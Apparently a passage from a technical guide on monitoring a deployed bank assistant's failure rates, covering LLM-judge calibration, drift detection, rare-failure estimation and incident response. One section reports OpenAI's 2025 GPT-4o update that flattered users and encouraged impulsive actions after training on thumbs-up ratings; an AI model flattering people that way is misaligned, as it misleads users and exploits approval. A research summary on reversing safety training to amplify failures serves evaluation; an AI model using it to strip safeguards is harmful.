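Fiedler's main concern is calibration, which means measuring a judge's error rates on labelled outputs. Labels are expensive, so a team may calibrate its judge on one model's outputs and reuse the result for another. Fiedler tested this with biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Two judges labelled the answers:

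| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, reused calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With reused calibration, both judges put the wrong model ahead, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The correction increased the error already present in the raw results. The judges assessed Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's; Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen and only 0.09 on Gemma. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but the intervals were then about 100 points wide. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

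A team can look for this problem by measuring J separately for each model and comparing the values, but similar values don't prove that reusing a calibration is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the reused calibration still gave Qwen a clear lead.

The bank could make the same mistake when it replaces the assistant's model. Suppose the new model halves the failure rate to 0.05%, but its longer answers raise the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. If the bank reuses its old calibration, the corrected rate will rise from 0.10% to 0.16%, and the bank may go back to the worse model.

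### Labels from the same traffic

The bank may already have a gold set, a collection of outputs that experts have carefully labelled to test judges and reviewers. A good gold set contains many failures and borderline cases, so it is unsuitable for correcting a monthly rate.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the month's traffic. If the bank picked some outputs with a higher probability than others, it has to weight them accordingly. Suppose half the outputs in the gold set are failures and the bank doesn't weight them. With its usual recall and false positive rate, the judge would flag 45.5% of the set, 4.5 points below the true 50%. The method would add those 4.5 points to the 1.09% of the month's outputs that the judge flagged, giving a failure rate of 5.6%, which is 56 times the true rate.

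The Rogan–Gladen correction takes only the judge's error rates from the gold set, so it can be used even when the share of failures there differs from the share in the month's outputs. Lee and colleagues regard this as an important advantage, but they acknowledge that an answer's length or style could change the error rates, which must be the same in both sets. A different share of borderline cases would almost certainly change them. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the acceptable outputs in the gold set, the corrected failure rate for the month would be about −11%.

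In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) test a judge on short explanations, written by a model at Netflix, of why a viewer might like a film or series. Their test set began with about 900 explanations, of which 54% were failures, although failures are far rarer in practice. They point out that scores on this set measure how well the judge agrees with people, not how many live explanations are bad.

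### When experts disagree

All these methods treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree or have a procedure for settling disputes. In practice, the judge may disagree with people largely because people disagree with each other.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how models respond when users challenge them. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels. Cohen's kappa for whether the model had kept to its original claim was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Since the judge agreed with an expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other, a better judge would probably not have helped much, but a clearer labelling rule might have.

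Some outputs have more than one defensible label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples from ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and factual accuracy where the right label depends on how the rater reads the instructions. At the bank, one expert might accept a link to a page about risk as "mentioning the risk of loss", while another might expect a sentence in the answer itself.

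The bank can send disputes to the person who decides referred cases, but it should also keep each expert's original label so that it can report how much the disputes affect the estimate. Suppose two experts read the same 1,000 flagged outputs. They agree that 70 are failures and disagree about another 26. The month's flagged outputs contain about 760 failures if both experts must agree and about 1,050 if one is enough, and reading more outputs would not close this gap.

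At Netflix, at least three people label each explanation in the weekly sample, and the majority decides. Kong and colleagues also use the disagreement among these people to set a standard for the judge. They score each person and the judge against the majority label, and require the judge to score at most two standard deviations below the average person. If people average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the judge needs at least 80%. This avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find hard, but a vague rule can make people disagree more and so make the standard easier to meet. If the standard deviation were 15 points, 60% would be enough.

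### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the model, its users, the rules or the judge that alters what the measurements mean. If the share of flagged outputs rises from 1.09% to 1.2%, the model may have got worse, or the judge's developer may have updated the judge.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates these explanations with a set of "anchors", which are old outputs with fixed human labels. The current judge labels the anchors repeatedly, mixed in with its normal work. Changes in the assistant can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's labels on them change, the judge has changed.

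To decide when a movement is more than chance, Li uses a kind of bet. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. After each anchor, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (g − g₀)

where g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, g₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses before seeing the score. A second bet, with the sign reversed, covers changes in the other direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A stake of 20 would therefore be a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however often the bank checked.

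Ordinary tests don't control the false alarm rate when they are repeated. When Li ran a common test with a nominal 5% error rate after every new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Monthly reports have the same problem. Even if the failure rate never changes, there is a 46% chance that at least one of twelve independent 95% intervals will miss it. Merad and colleagues' software includes intervals designed for repeated checks.

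Li tested the anchors by replacing one version of a Gemini judge with another. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five ordinary outputs, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 outputs. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only four runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set of anchors. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the assistant look worse. In 10 of 120 runs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the assistant, even at the setting that waits longest.

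These changes moved average scores by several percentage points. The bank has to worry about a change of only 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate, which 200 anchors would not reveal. To look for a change that small, it can run the new version of the judge on 100,000 outputs that the old version has already labelled, at a cost of about $1,350. If the false positive rate has risen by 0.05 points, the new version will flag about 50 more outputs. People need to read only the outputs on which the two versions disagree. The bank should also run the old version a second time, if it is still available, to see how many labels change by chance.

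Anchors can't reveal every kind of drift. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged judge can start to disagree with people more often because the outputs it labels have changed. If the bank starts selling mortgages through the assistant, the judge may do badly on mortgage answers while its labels on the old anchors stay the same. *PromptOps* also warns that rewriting a judge's prompt to fix known mistakes can introduce new ones in cases it used to handle well.

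| What changes | What the anchors show | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | Labels may move | Compare both versions and read the disagreements |
| The assistant's model or instructions | Nothing | Label a new random sample of its outputs |
| Customers' questions | Nothing | Label new outputs on the new subjects |
| A written rule | Old human labels may be wrong | Relabel the anchors and apply both rules for a month |

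Netflix labels about 300 new explanations a week and deliberately includes more for newly added titles. During a five-week test, the judge met its standard every week, so the procedure for retraining it has never run in live use. Reviewers still found problems that the agreement scores did not show, such as explanations comparing two stand-up comedy specials that shared a few descriptive tags but came from very different cultures. Kong and colleagues handle such patterns by changing the written guidelines, which apply to both people and the judge.

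### What to report with the rate

A failure rate of "0.09%" means little on its own. Suppose the bank uses the best split from the previous section, and its reviewers find 38 failures among 460 flagged outputs and none among 1,540 unflagged ones. It could report:

> In May, an estimated 0.09% of the assistant's outputs broke the bank's rules, and the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.36%. Reviewers read 460 flagged and 1,540 unflagged outputs, chosen at random within each group, and found 38 failures, all among the flagged outputs. The judge flagged 1.09% of all outputs, but most of its flags were wrong. The model, the rules and the judge did not change during the month.

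A manager who saw only the 0.09% would not know that the upper limit is four times as high.

The bank should also state whether the rate covers everything the model wrote or only what customers received, and which version of the rules the reviewers applied. According to Fiedler's checklist, a report of a rate that relies on a judge's labels should also name any correction and state how many labelled outputs it used and whether they came from the same model. The report should give the judge's recall, false positive rate and J, each with an interval. It should also state which sources of uncertainty the main interval covers, since an interval that accounts only for which outputs were sampled leaves out uncertainty about the judge.

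If two experts labelled the sample, the bank should give the rate under each reading of the disputed cases. If the assistant's model, the rules or the judge changes mid-month, the bank should report separate rates for the days before and after. A comparison between two models needs J for each. If those values are low or far apart, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

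## Finding rare failures that a sample will miss

Suppose the bank assistant shows one customer another's full account history once in every million outputs, or about once a month. A monthly random sample of 2,000 outputs has a 0.2% chance of including that month's leak, so the bank would expect to find one about every 42 years. If reviewers instead read 460 flagged outputs and 1,540 others, the chance rises to about 4%, provided the judge flags 90% of leaks. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in a random sample of 2,000 rules out only rates above 0.15%, or 1,500 leaks a month.

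The bank can't conclude much from a month without leaks either. If leaks occur independently at this rate, 37% of months will have none and 26% will have two or more. To find such failures, the bank has to look where they are likely to be, but it can't estimate the overall failure rate from what it finds there.

### Complaints and appeals

Suppose 2% of customers who receive a wrong answer complain. If 400 customers receive the same wrong fee, the bank can expect eight complaints. If one customer sees another's account history, the bank depends on that one person to report it, because the customer whose history leaked doesn't know. People probably report a leak more readily than a wrong fee, but complaints still reveal widespread errors much more reliably than single serious ones.

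Appeals reveal a different kind of mistake. A customer appeals by asking a person to reconsider something the assistant did, such as refusing to explain a charge or replacing an answer with standard text. The judge checks for bad answers, so it may pass a polite but mistaken refusal. Appeals will still miss mistaken refusals that customers believe are correct.

Neither count gives a rate, because the bank doesn't know what share of affected people report an error. If the logs show that 400 customers were given the wrong fee, the bank can calculate what share of them reported it, but customers may report a missing risk warning far less often.

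### Searching past logs

One complaint can help the bank find many other failures. If the wrong fee came from version 14 of the page on early repayment, staff can search the logs for every output that used version 14. This works better than searching for "0.4%", which would miss "£4 for every £1,000". Software can also search by meaning, using the same lists of numbers used to group conversations by topic. This will find reworded versions of the error, but also many correct answers on the same subject.

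The bank can search for some leaks without waiting for a complaint. It can create a fictional customer with an unusual balance, such as £48,213.77, and search every output for that number. If the number appears in anyone else's conversation, the assistant has leaked it. This method would reveal a fault that mixes up many accounts, but probably not one that affects a single real customer.

A search finds only failures that resemble what staff looked for, so its count is a minimum. The count also depends on how much they search. If staff run three searches in May and 20 in June, they may find more failures in June even if the assistant has improved.

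### Test questions for the live assistant

The bank can also write questions with known answers and put them to the assistant every day. With 200 such questions, it could find a wrong fee on a web page within a day, before many customers had asked about it. The software should mark these conversations as tests so that they aren't counted in the failure rate.

Outside groups test public chatbots in the same way. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group, which put 2,400 prompts to six models before the 2026 US midterm elections. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting, such as how to register, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked each question once in English and once in Spanish. For the ordinary questions,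 they prepared full answers from official sources. A language model compared each response with the prepared answer, and then seven analysts classified it.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Fall in Spanish, in points | Route used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 | Developer interface |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 | Developer interface |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 | Developer interface |
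| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 | Developer interface |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 | Developer interface |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 23 | Consumer chatbot |

Each English percentage comes from 150 answers, which is too few to rank the bottom four. The 95% interval for Muse Spark runs from about 53% to 69%. The overall error rate depends on what counts as an error. In English, 29% of the answers fell short, but more than half of these were correct and left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. About 12% of all English answers were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark, for example, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

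The results from the leading questions were much more reassuring, as no model endorsed the false claims more than 4% of the time. If the bank tested its assistant only with provocative questions, it could similarly miss errors in ordinary answers about fees.

### Testing the route that customers use

De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which let software send prompts directly to a model. They warn that these interfaces may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards in the consumer products. A voter might therefore have received a different, and possibly better, answer than the test recorded. Meta offered no such interface for Muse Spark, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand. As a result, the comparison between Muse Spark and the others cannot separate differences between the models from the effects of how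 they were accessed.

A larger test, run by the consultancy Dewey Digital for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, covered products as well as models. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The test found large differences in accuracy between products and significant gaps between English and Spanish.

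States United's *AI and Elections* describes a test closer to what voters experience. In early 2026, the researchers collected 402 responses through a free ChatGPT account, a private browsing session with Google's AI, and a Google account with a history of browsing material sceptical about elections. The Google account could show whether a person's history affects the answers, which a test without an account cannot.

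The route matters even more for the bank assistant, because a question sent straight to the model would bypass the bank's standing instructions, its web pages, its filters and the customer's account record. The test would miss an outdated page and might flag an insult that the bank's filter would have blocked. The bank should send its test questions through the chat window on its website, using test accounts, and repeat some of them in its phone app and in other languages. If that is too slow for every question, it can send a few hundred through both routes and compare the results.

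### Whether test questions resemble real ones

Even a test through the right route measures the failure rate only for the questions it includes. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because of recent changes to voting rules and past controversies, so they don't present their results as typical of the country. They also asked each question in a new conversation, whereas real users add details and ask follow-up questions.

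The bank can correct for part of this difference. Suppose half its test questions are routine and the assistant answers them all correctly. The other half concern unusual loans, and the assistant gets 20% of these wrong. The failure rate in the test is 10%. But if only 0.4% of customers' questions concern unusual loans, the estimate for real traffic is

(99.6% × 0%) + (0.4% × 20%) = 0.08%

The calculation assumes that customers' questions about unusual loans are as hard as the test questions about them. Staff tend to write clear, complete test questions, so customers' questions may be harder. The calculation also leaves out subjects nobody thought to test.

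The bank can also take a random sample of customers' logged questions and put them to the assistant again. These questions are as representative as any test questions can be, and the bank can use them to compare two models before switching. They work less well in long conversations, because a customer's third message responds to the old model's second answer.

### Running the same prompt again

If a prompt produces a failure with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N runs is

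1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, this is about 5% for five runs and 78% for 150.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried both numbers of runs on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
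| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The extra runs hardly changed the overall rate, but they revealed two to three times as many prompts that could cause a failure. Repeating each question 150 times is therefore much more useful to a bank that wants to know which questions are dangerous than to one that only wants a failure rate for the whole set.

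Running every prompt 150 times is expensive, since it produces about 854,000 responses, nearly as many as the bank assistant writes in a month. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore trained a small model to predict which prompts would fail, using their wording and the results of their first five runs. Among prompts that had not yet failed, the 10% ranked most likely to fail contained 25.4% of those that later failed for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Choosing prompts similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well, so the bank could rerun questions that resemble known failures instead of training a model.

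Some of the newly found failures may be labelling errors. An automatic judge labelled the responses, and agreed with one of the researchers on only 80% of a sample of 200. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would, over 150 runs, mark 14% of prompts that never really fail as having failed at least once. That is close to the 16% of Qwen's prompts that passed the first five runs and failed later, so a person should read the failures before anyone acts on them.

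### Steering towards failures and weighting the result back

Rare-event estimation tries to find more failures and still produce a rate. Software deliberately generates more of the cases likely to fail, then gives each one less weight. The principle is the same as in weighted sampling of logs, except that the software creates new outputs instead of choosing among stored ones. Let P(x) be the normal probability of case x, Q(x) its probability after steering, and f(x) 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With N cases drawn from Q, the estimate is

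p̂ = (1/N) × Σ f(x_i) × P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

Suppose a bank's model misquotes a fee in 10 of every million outputs, and nine of those ten concern fixed-rate loans, which make up 1% of traffic. A random sample of 100,000 test runs would contain one failure on average. If the bank instead devotes half the runs to fixed-rate loans, it can expect 45 failures there. Each counts as 1%/50% = 0.02 of a failure, so the 45 count as 0.9 failures in 100,000 runs, which gives an estimate of 9 in a million.

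The other half of the runs can distort the estimate, because each failure there counts as 99%/50% = 1.98. These runs usually contain no failures, which makes the estimate slightly low, but about one time in 20 they contain one and the estimate jumps to about 29 in a million. The method works best when nearly all failures occur in places the bank can identify.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that failures can be highly concentrated in certain inputs. They varied the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. When asked for 2/7 of 84 golf balls, for example, it answered 12 instead of 24.

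To find such patterns automatically, their program starts with random versions of a problem. It records which names and numbers appear in the failures, makes those more likely in the next round, and repeats this ten times. Finally, it mixes in some ordinary random versions so that every version can still be selected.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, random testing needed 156 times as many runs as this method to give an equally precise estimate. Most of the other gains were above 2, but some were close to 1, which means almost no saving. The largest gain depended on an unusual definition of failure. The researchers asked each question 16 times and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong, which excludes occasional errors. With four answers instead of 16, the gain on the same problem was between 1.1 and 1.3. A bank customer receives one answer, so the bank's gains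 will probably be closer to the lower figures.

Still, the approach suits questions about fees. The bank could write a template such as "What would it cost to repay a [product] of [amount] with [number] years left?" and calculate the correct answers with an ordinary program. To get a rate that applies to customers, it would have to set P from the products and amounts in its logs.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that steers a model's answers towards rare failures without changing the prompt. A program starts many answers to one prompt, pauses them at intervals, and copies those that seem to be heading towards failure. Suppose two of 100 unfinished drafts are becoming abusive, and each draft has a weight of 1%. The program replaces these two with 50 copies that share their combined weight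 of 2%, so each copy has a weight of 0.04%. It cuts the other 98 drafts to 50, which share the remaining 98%. The model then continues every draft separately. If 10 of the copies end as failures and no other draft does, the estimated failure probability is 10 × 0.04% = 0.4%.

The estimate averages out to the true probability over many repetitions however the program groups the drafts, but poor grouping makes it less precise. The researchers tested this with TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping used the model's internal calculations early in the story and a toxicity score later, and it made the method as precise as ordinary sampling with about 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made it only as precise as ordinary sampling with 0.38 times as many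 samples, because the opening words rarely show whether a story will become toxic.

Even with the best grouping, estimates from separate trials of 14,336 drafts each typically differed from their average by more than the true probability. The method also covers only one prompt at a time, and a bank that rents a closed model usually can't see the model's internal calculations. But the same drafts remain usable if the definition of a failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, estimates from the better groupings stayed within 3% of the reference figure, while two rival methods were off by up to 61%.

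Developers have another option, because they hold copies of a model from before and after its safety training. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reverse the effect of that training until failures become common. For each possible next token, they calculate

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − log Z

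where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the original, and higher values exaggerate the original's faults. In one coding test, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at an α of 4.5. From the token probabilities in those failures, the researchers estimated how quickly the failure rate falls as α decreases, and extended the trend back to the trained model.

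Thirty-seven of 41 such estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct testing. The method needed up to about 1,000 labelled outputs to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, while direct testing can need hundreds of thousands. That accuracy is enough to distinguish one failure a month from 100, but not to show that a new version has halved the rate.

### Forecasting from a small test

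The bank may also want to know before launch whether a failure absent from 1,000 test questions will appear among a million real ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the probability that each test question produces the failure, even if no failure has occurred. They focus on the riskiest questions. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one question in n exceeds. They convert it to a score,

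ψ(n) = −log(−log Q(n))

and find that, for the riskiest questions, the score rises in a nearly straight line as log n increases. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

In practice, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent of the failure probability by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 fails with probability 10^−5 and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has gone from −5 to −4, a factor of four-fifths. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold increase, the exponent will be −3.2 for the riskiest question in 10,000, −2.56 in 100,000 and −2.05 in a million. The riskiest of the bank's million monthly questions would then fail about 0.9% of the time, 90 times as often as the riskiest question in the test.

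Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using questions designed to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

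Measuring probabilities as small as 10^−5 is difficult for a deployer. The researchers mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. Without token probabilities, the bank would have to run each question hundreds of thousands of times. The forecast also assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as customers' questions, so it may not hold if staff wrote the test questions themselves.

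## From alert to correction and report

Suppose that in one week the assistant gives 400 customers a wrong fee because of a faulty edit to the bank's page on early repayment, and also shows one customer another's balance. The bank should act on the leaked balance as soon as someone confirms it, because a single leak proves that the software can mix up accounts. One wrong fee is much weaker evidence of a new fault, since the assistant produces about 1,000 failures in an ordinary month. To notice the faulty page, the bank has to track the failure rate and decide how large an increase should trigger an alert.

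In the NIST workshops, Rao and colleagues heard that it is often unclear what to do after monitoring detects an anomaly. The bank should therefore list in advance the outputs that need an immediate response, such as those that expose another person's data, and name who will respond at night.

### The smallest rise an alert can detect

Dobi and colleagues give a formula for comparing two seven-day averages. Let h be the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for one day's estimate, and p the usual failure rate. The smallest relative change that the comparison can reliably detect is

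(1.96 + 0.84)/1.96 × √(2/7) × h/p ≈ 0.76 × h/p

The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Averaging over seven days divides the variance by seven, and comparing two averages doubles it. If the half-width is 20% of the usual rate, the comparison can detect a shift of about 15%. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy area and can typically detect shifts of 5% to 6.5%.

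The formula assumes that the errors in the daily estimates are independent. In practice, a new topic, a changed rule or an update to the judge can push several days' estimates in the same direction. If ρ_ℓ is the correlation between estimates ℓ days apart, the variance of a seven-day average grows by a factor of

1 + 2 × Σ (1 − ℓ/7) × ρ_ℓ

where ℓ runs from 1 to 6. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day. The factor is then about 2.4, and the detectable shift rises from 15% to about 24%, even if the two weeks are independent of each other. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a best case and check it against past data. In many policy areas, they find that ambiguous rules and changing topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, so extra labels alone would not help much.

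The bank's reviewers read about 67 outputs a day. Even with the best split between flagged and unflagged outputs, the daily estimate has a half-width of about 0.31 percentage points, three times the failure rate. The rate would have to rise from 0.1% to about 0.34% before comparing one week with another could reliably detect the change. To detect a 15% rise, reviewers would have to read about 16,000 outputs a day, which is more than 530 hours of work.

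The 400 wrong fees raise that week's failure rate to about 0.27%, so the human sample has only about an even chance of revealing them. The change is clearer in the judge's flags. The judge flags about 2,540 outputs (1.09%) in an ordinary week, and the wrong fees add about 360, raising the share to 1.24%. Chance alone would rarely move the share by more than 0.06 percentage points from one week to the next. But judge drift could cause the same rise, so the bank should treat it only as a reason to investigate.

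### From the alert to the repair

Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect until someone has checked it, because labelling errors mostly push the measured rate up when violations are rare. The bank can follow a similar procedure, with extra steps for repairing the damage:

1. Relabel the same outputs. Running the judge again on the week's 2,900 flagged outputs costs about $40. A few borderline flags will always disappear, but if many more disappear than usual, the judge may have had a temporary fault.
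2. Have an expert confirm the outputs that affect the estimate most. With the best split, each unflagged failure in the human sample represents about 640 outputs and each flagged one about 24, so the expert should start with the unflagged ones.
3. Separate a real change from judge drift. Reviewers can read 200 of the week's flagged outputs, chosen at random, in about seven hours. They should find about 39 failures if the faulty page caused the rise, but only about 14 if the judge has started flagging more acceptable outputs. The fixed anchor outputs described earlier provide another check. If the judge has changed, staff measure its error rates again and correct the figures for the affected days.
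4. Contain the failure, so that no more customers receive it.
5. Search past logs for the same failure. Staff should look for every answer that used the faulty page, because the judge will have missed about 40 of the 400.
6. Correct the record with those affected. The bank writes to all 400 customers with the right fee and explains what it will do for anyone who acted on the wrong one.
7. Add the case to the regular tests. The new test should fail with the faulty page and pass with the corrected one. If it passes with both, it wouldn't have caught the error.

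The order is different for a leaked balance. Once someone has confirmed the leak, the bank should contain it first, because every further hour may expose another customer.

Some violating posts at Pinterest get many views and appear in the sample day after day. Experts sort these posts into ambiguous cases, new threats and labelling mistakes. Ambiguous cases lead to a clearer policy, new threats lead to changes in enforcement, and labelling mistakes lead to a better test set or prompt.

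Finding the cause also requires a history of changes to the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, a loan officer passes on the customer's complaint. Investigators can find the model version and instructions in the log, but they also need to know who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. The researchers propose a single chronological record of technical changes and approvals that reveals any later tampering. At the bank, such a record would show that someone edited the page on early repayment the day before the number of flags began to rise.

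### Ways to contain a failure

The times in this table are rough estimates for a bank that has prepared each measure in advance.

| Measure | Time needed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | Minutes to hours | Blocks some good answers and misses reworded failures |
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | May not always work, and can change unrelated answers |
| Withdraw the feature | Minutes | Sends customers to staff, including those who would have received good answers |
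| Return to an earlier model version | Hours to a day | Brings back old faults and loses newer improvements |

The right measure depends on the cause. Returning to an earlier model would not correct the wrong fee, because that model would read the same page, so the bank has to correct the page. Until then, it can withdraw answers about early repayment. If 200 customers a day ask about this and staff need six minutes for each, that adds 20 hours of work a day. Blocking only answers that contain the wrong figure would interrupt fewer customers but let some wrong answers through.

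To deal with the leaked balance, the bank should switch off the model's access to account data until it finds the fault. Adding an instruction such as "never reveal another customer's data" would be a poor remedy. If the software has attached the wrong record to the prompt, the prompt may contain nothing to show that the balance belongs to someone else.

Changed instructions also need a test, because the model may sometimes fail to follow them. If staff ask the affected question 300 times and see no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate for that question below about 1%. Returning to an earlier model takes more preparation. A deployer that rents its model can go back only while the developer still offers the old version, which may not work well with instructions that staff have since rewritten.

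### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the warning signs before the release and the fix that followed.

The standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions, and it released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

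The trial with users may have been misleading because of how OpenAI had trained the update. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures in its trials with users, so a model that had learned to please people could do well in them. A bank that relied on customer satisfaction scores could make a similar mistake, because customers will probably like an assistant that promises them fee waivers they can't have.

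The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, as well as concern among AI experts and former executives. These sources don't establish whether OpenAI's internal signals would have been enough without the complaints.

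Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a more complete repair by returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to The Decoder (2025). The release and repair took about five days in total, during which the bank assistant would produce about 167,000 outputs.

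OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes had lacked detail. Because a developer may not announce every change that matters, a deployer needs to run its own tests regularly.

### Which failures the bank has to report

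The two laws most likely to require a report in the EU have different definitions and deadlines.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a personal-data breach to the regulator | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | In force |
| Tell the people affected by a high-risk breach | The organisation responsible for the data | Without undue delay | In force |
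| Report a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | The provider | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Tell the provider and authorities about a serious incident | The deployer of a high-risk system | Immediately | Starts on the same dates |

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a personal-data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Showing one customer another's balance is a breach, even if nobody attacked the system, but a wrong repayment fee or an insult is not. An invented accusation against a real person may violate the regulation's accuracy requirement, but it normally isn't a breach, because it discloses no data that the bank held.

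The bank doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must still record the breach. This might apply if a stranger saw a balance without a name or account number. An account history that reveals payments to a cancer clinic would probably create a high risk, so the bank would have to tell the customer as well as the regulator.

The 72 hours include weekends and start when the bank is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. A flag from the judge would rarely provide that certainty, but a reviewer's confirmation probably would. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. The bank should plan for 72 hours unless that proposal becomes law.

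The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers much graver harm. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an AI system must have directly or indirectly led to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that companies have criticised these terms as vague. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025.

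The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so the bank assistant's failures would not trigger it. But if the bank used a model to assess loan applications, and the model rejected people because of their ethnic origin, the bank would probably have to report a serious incident.

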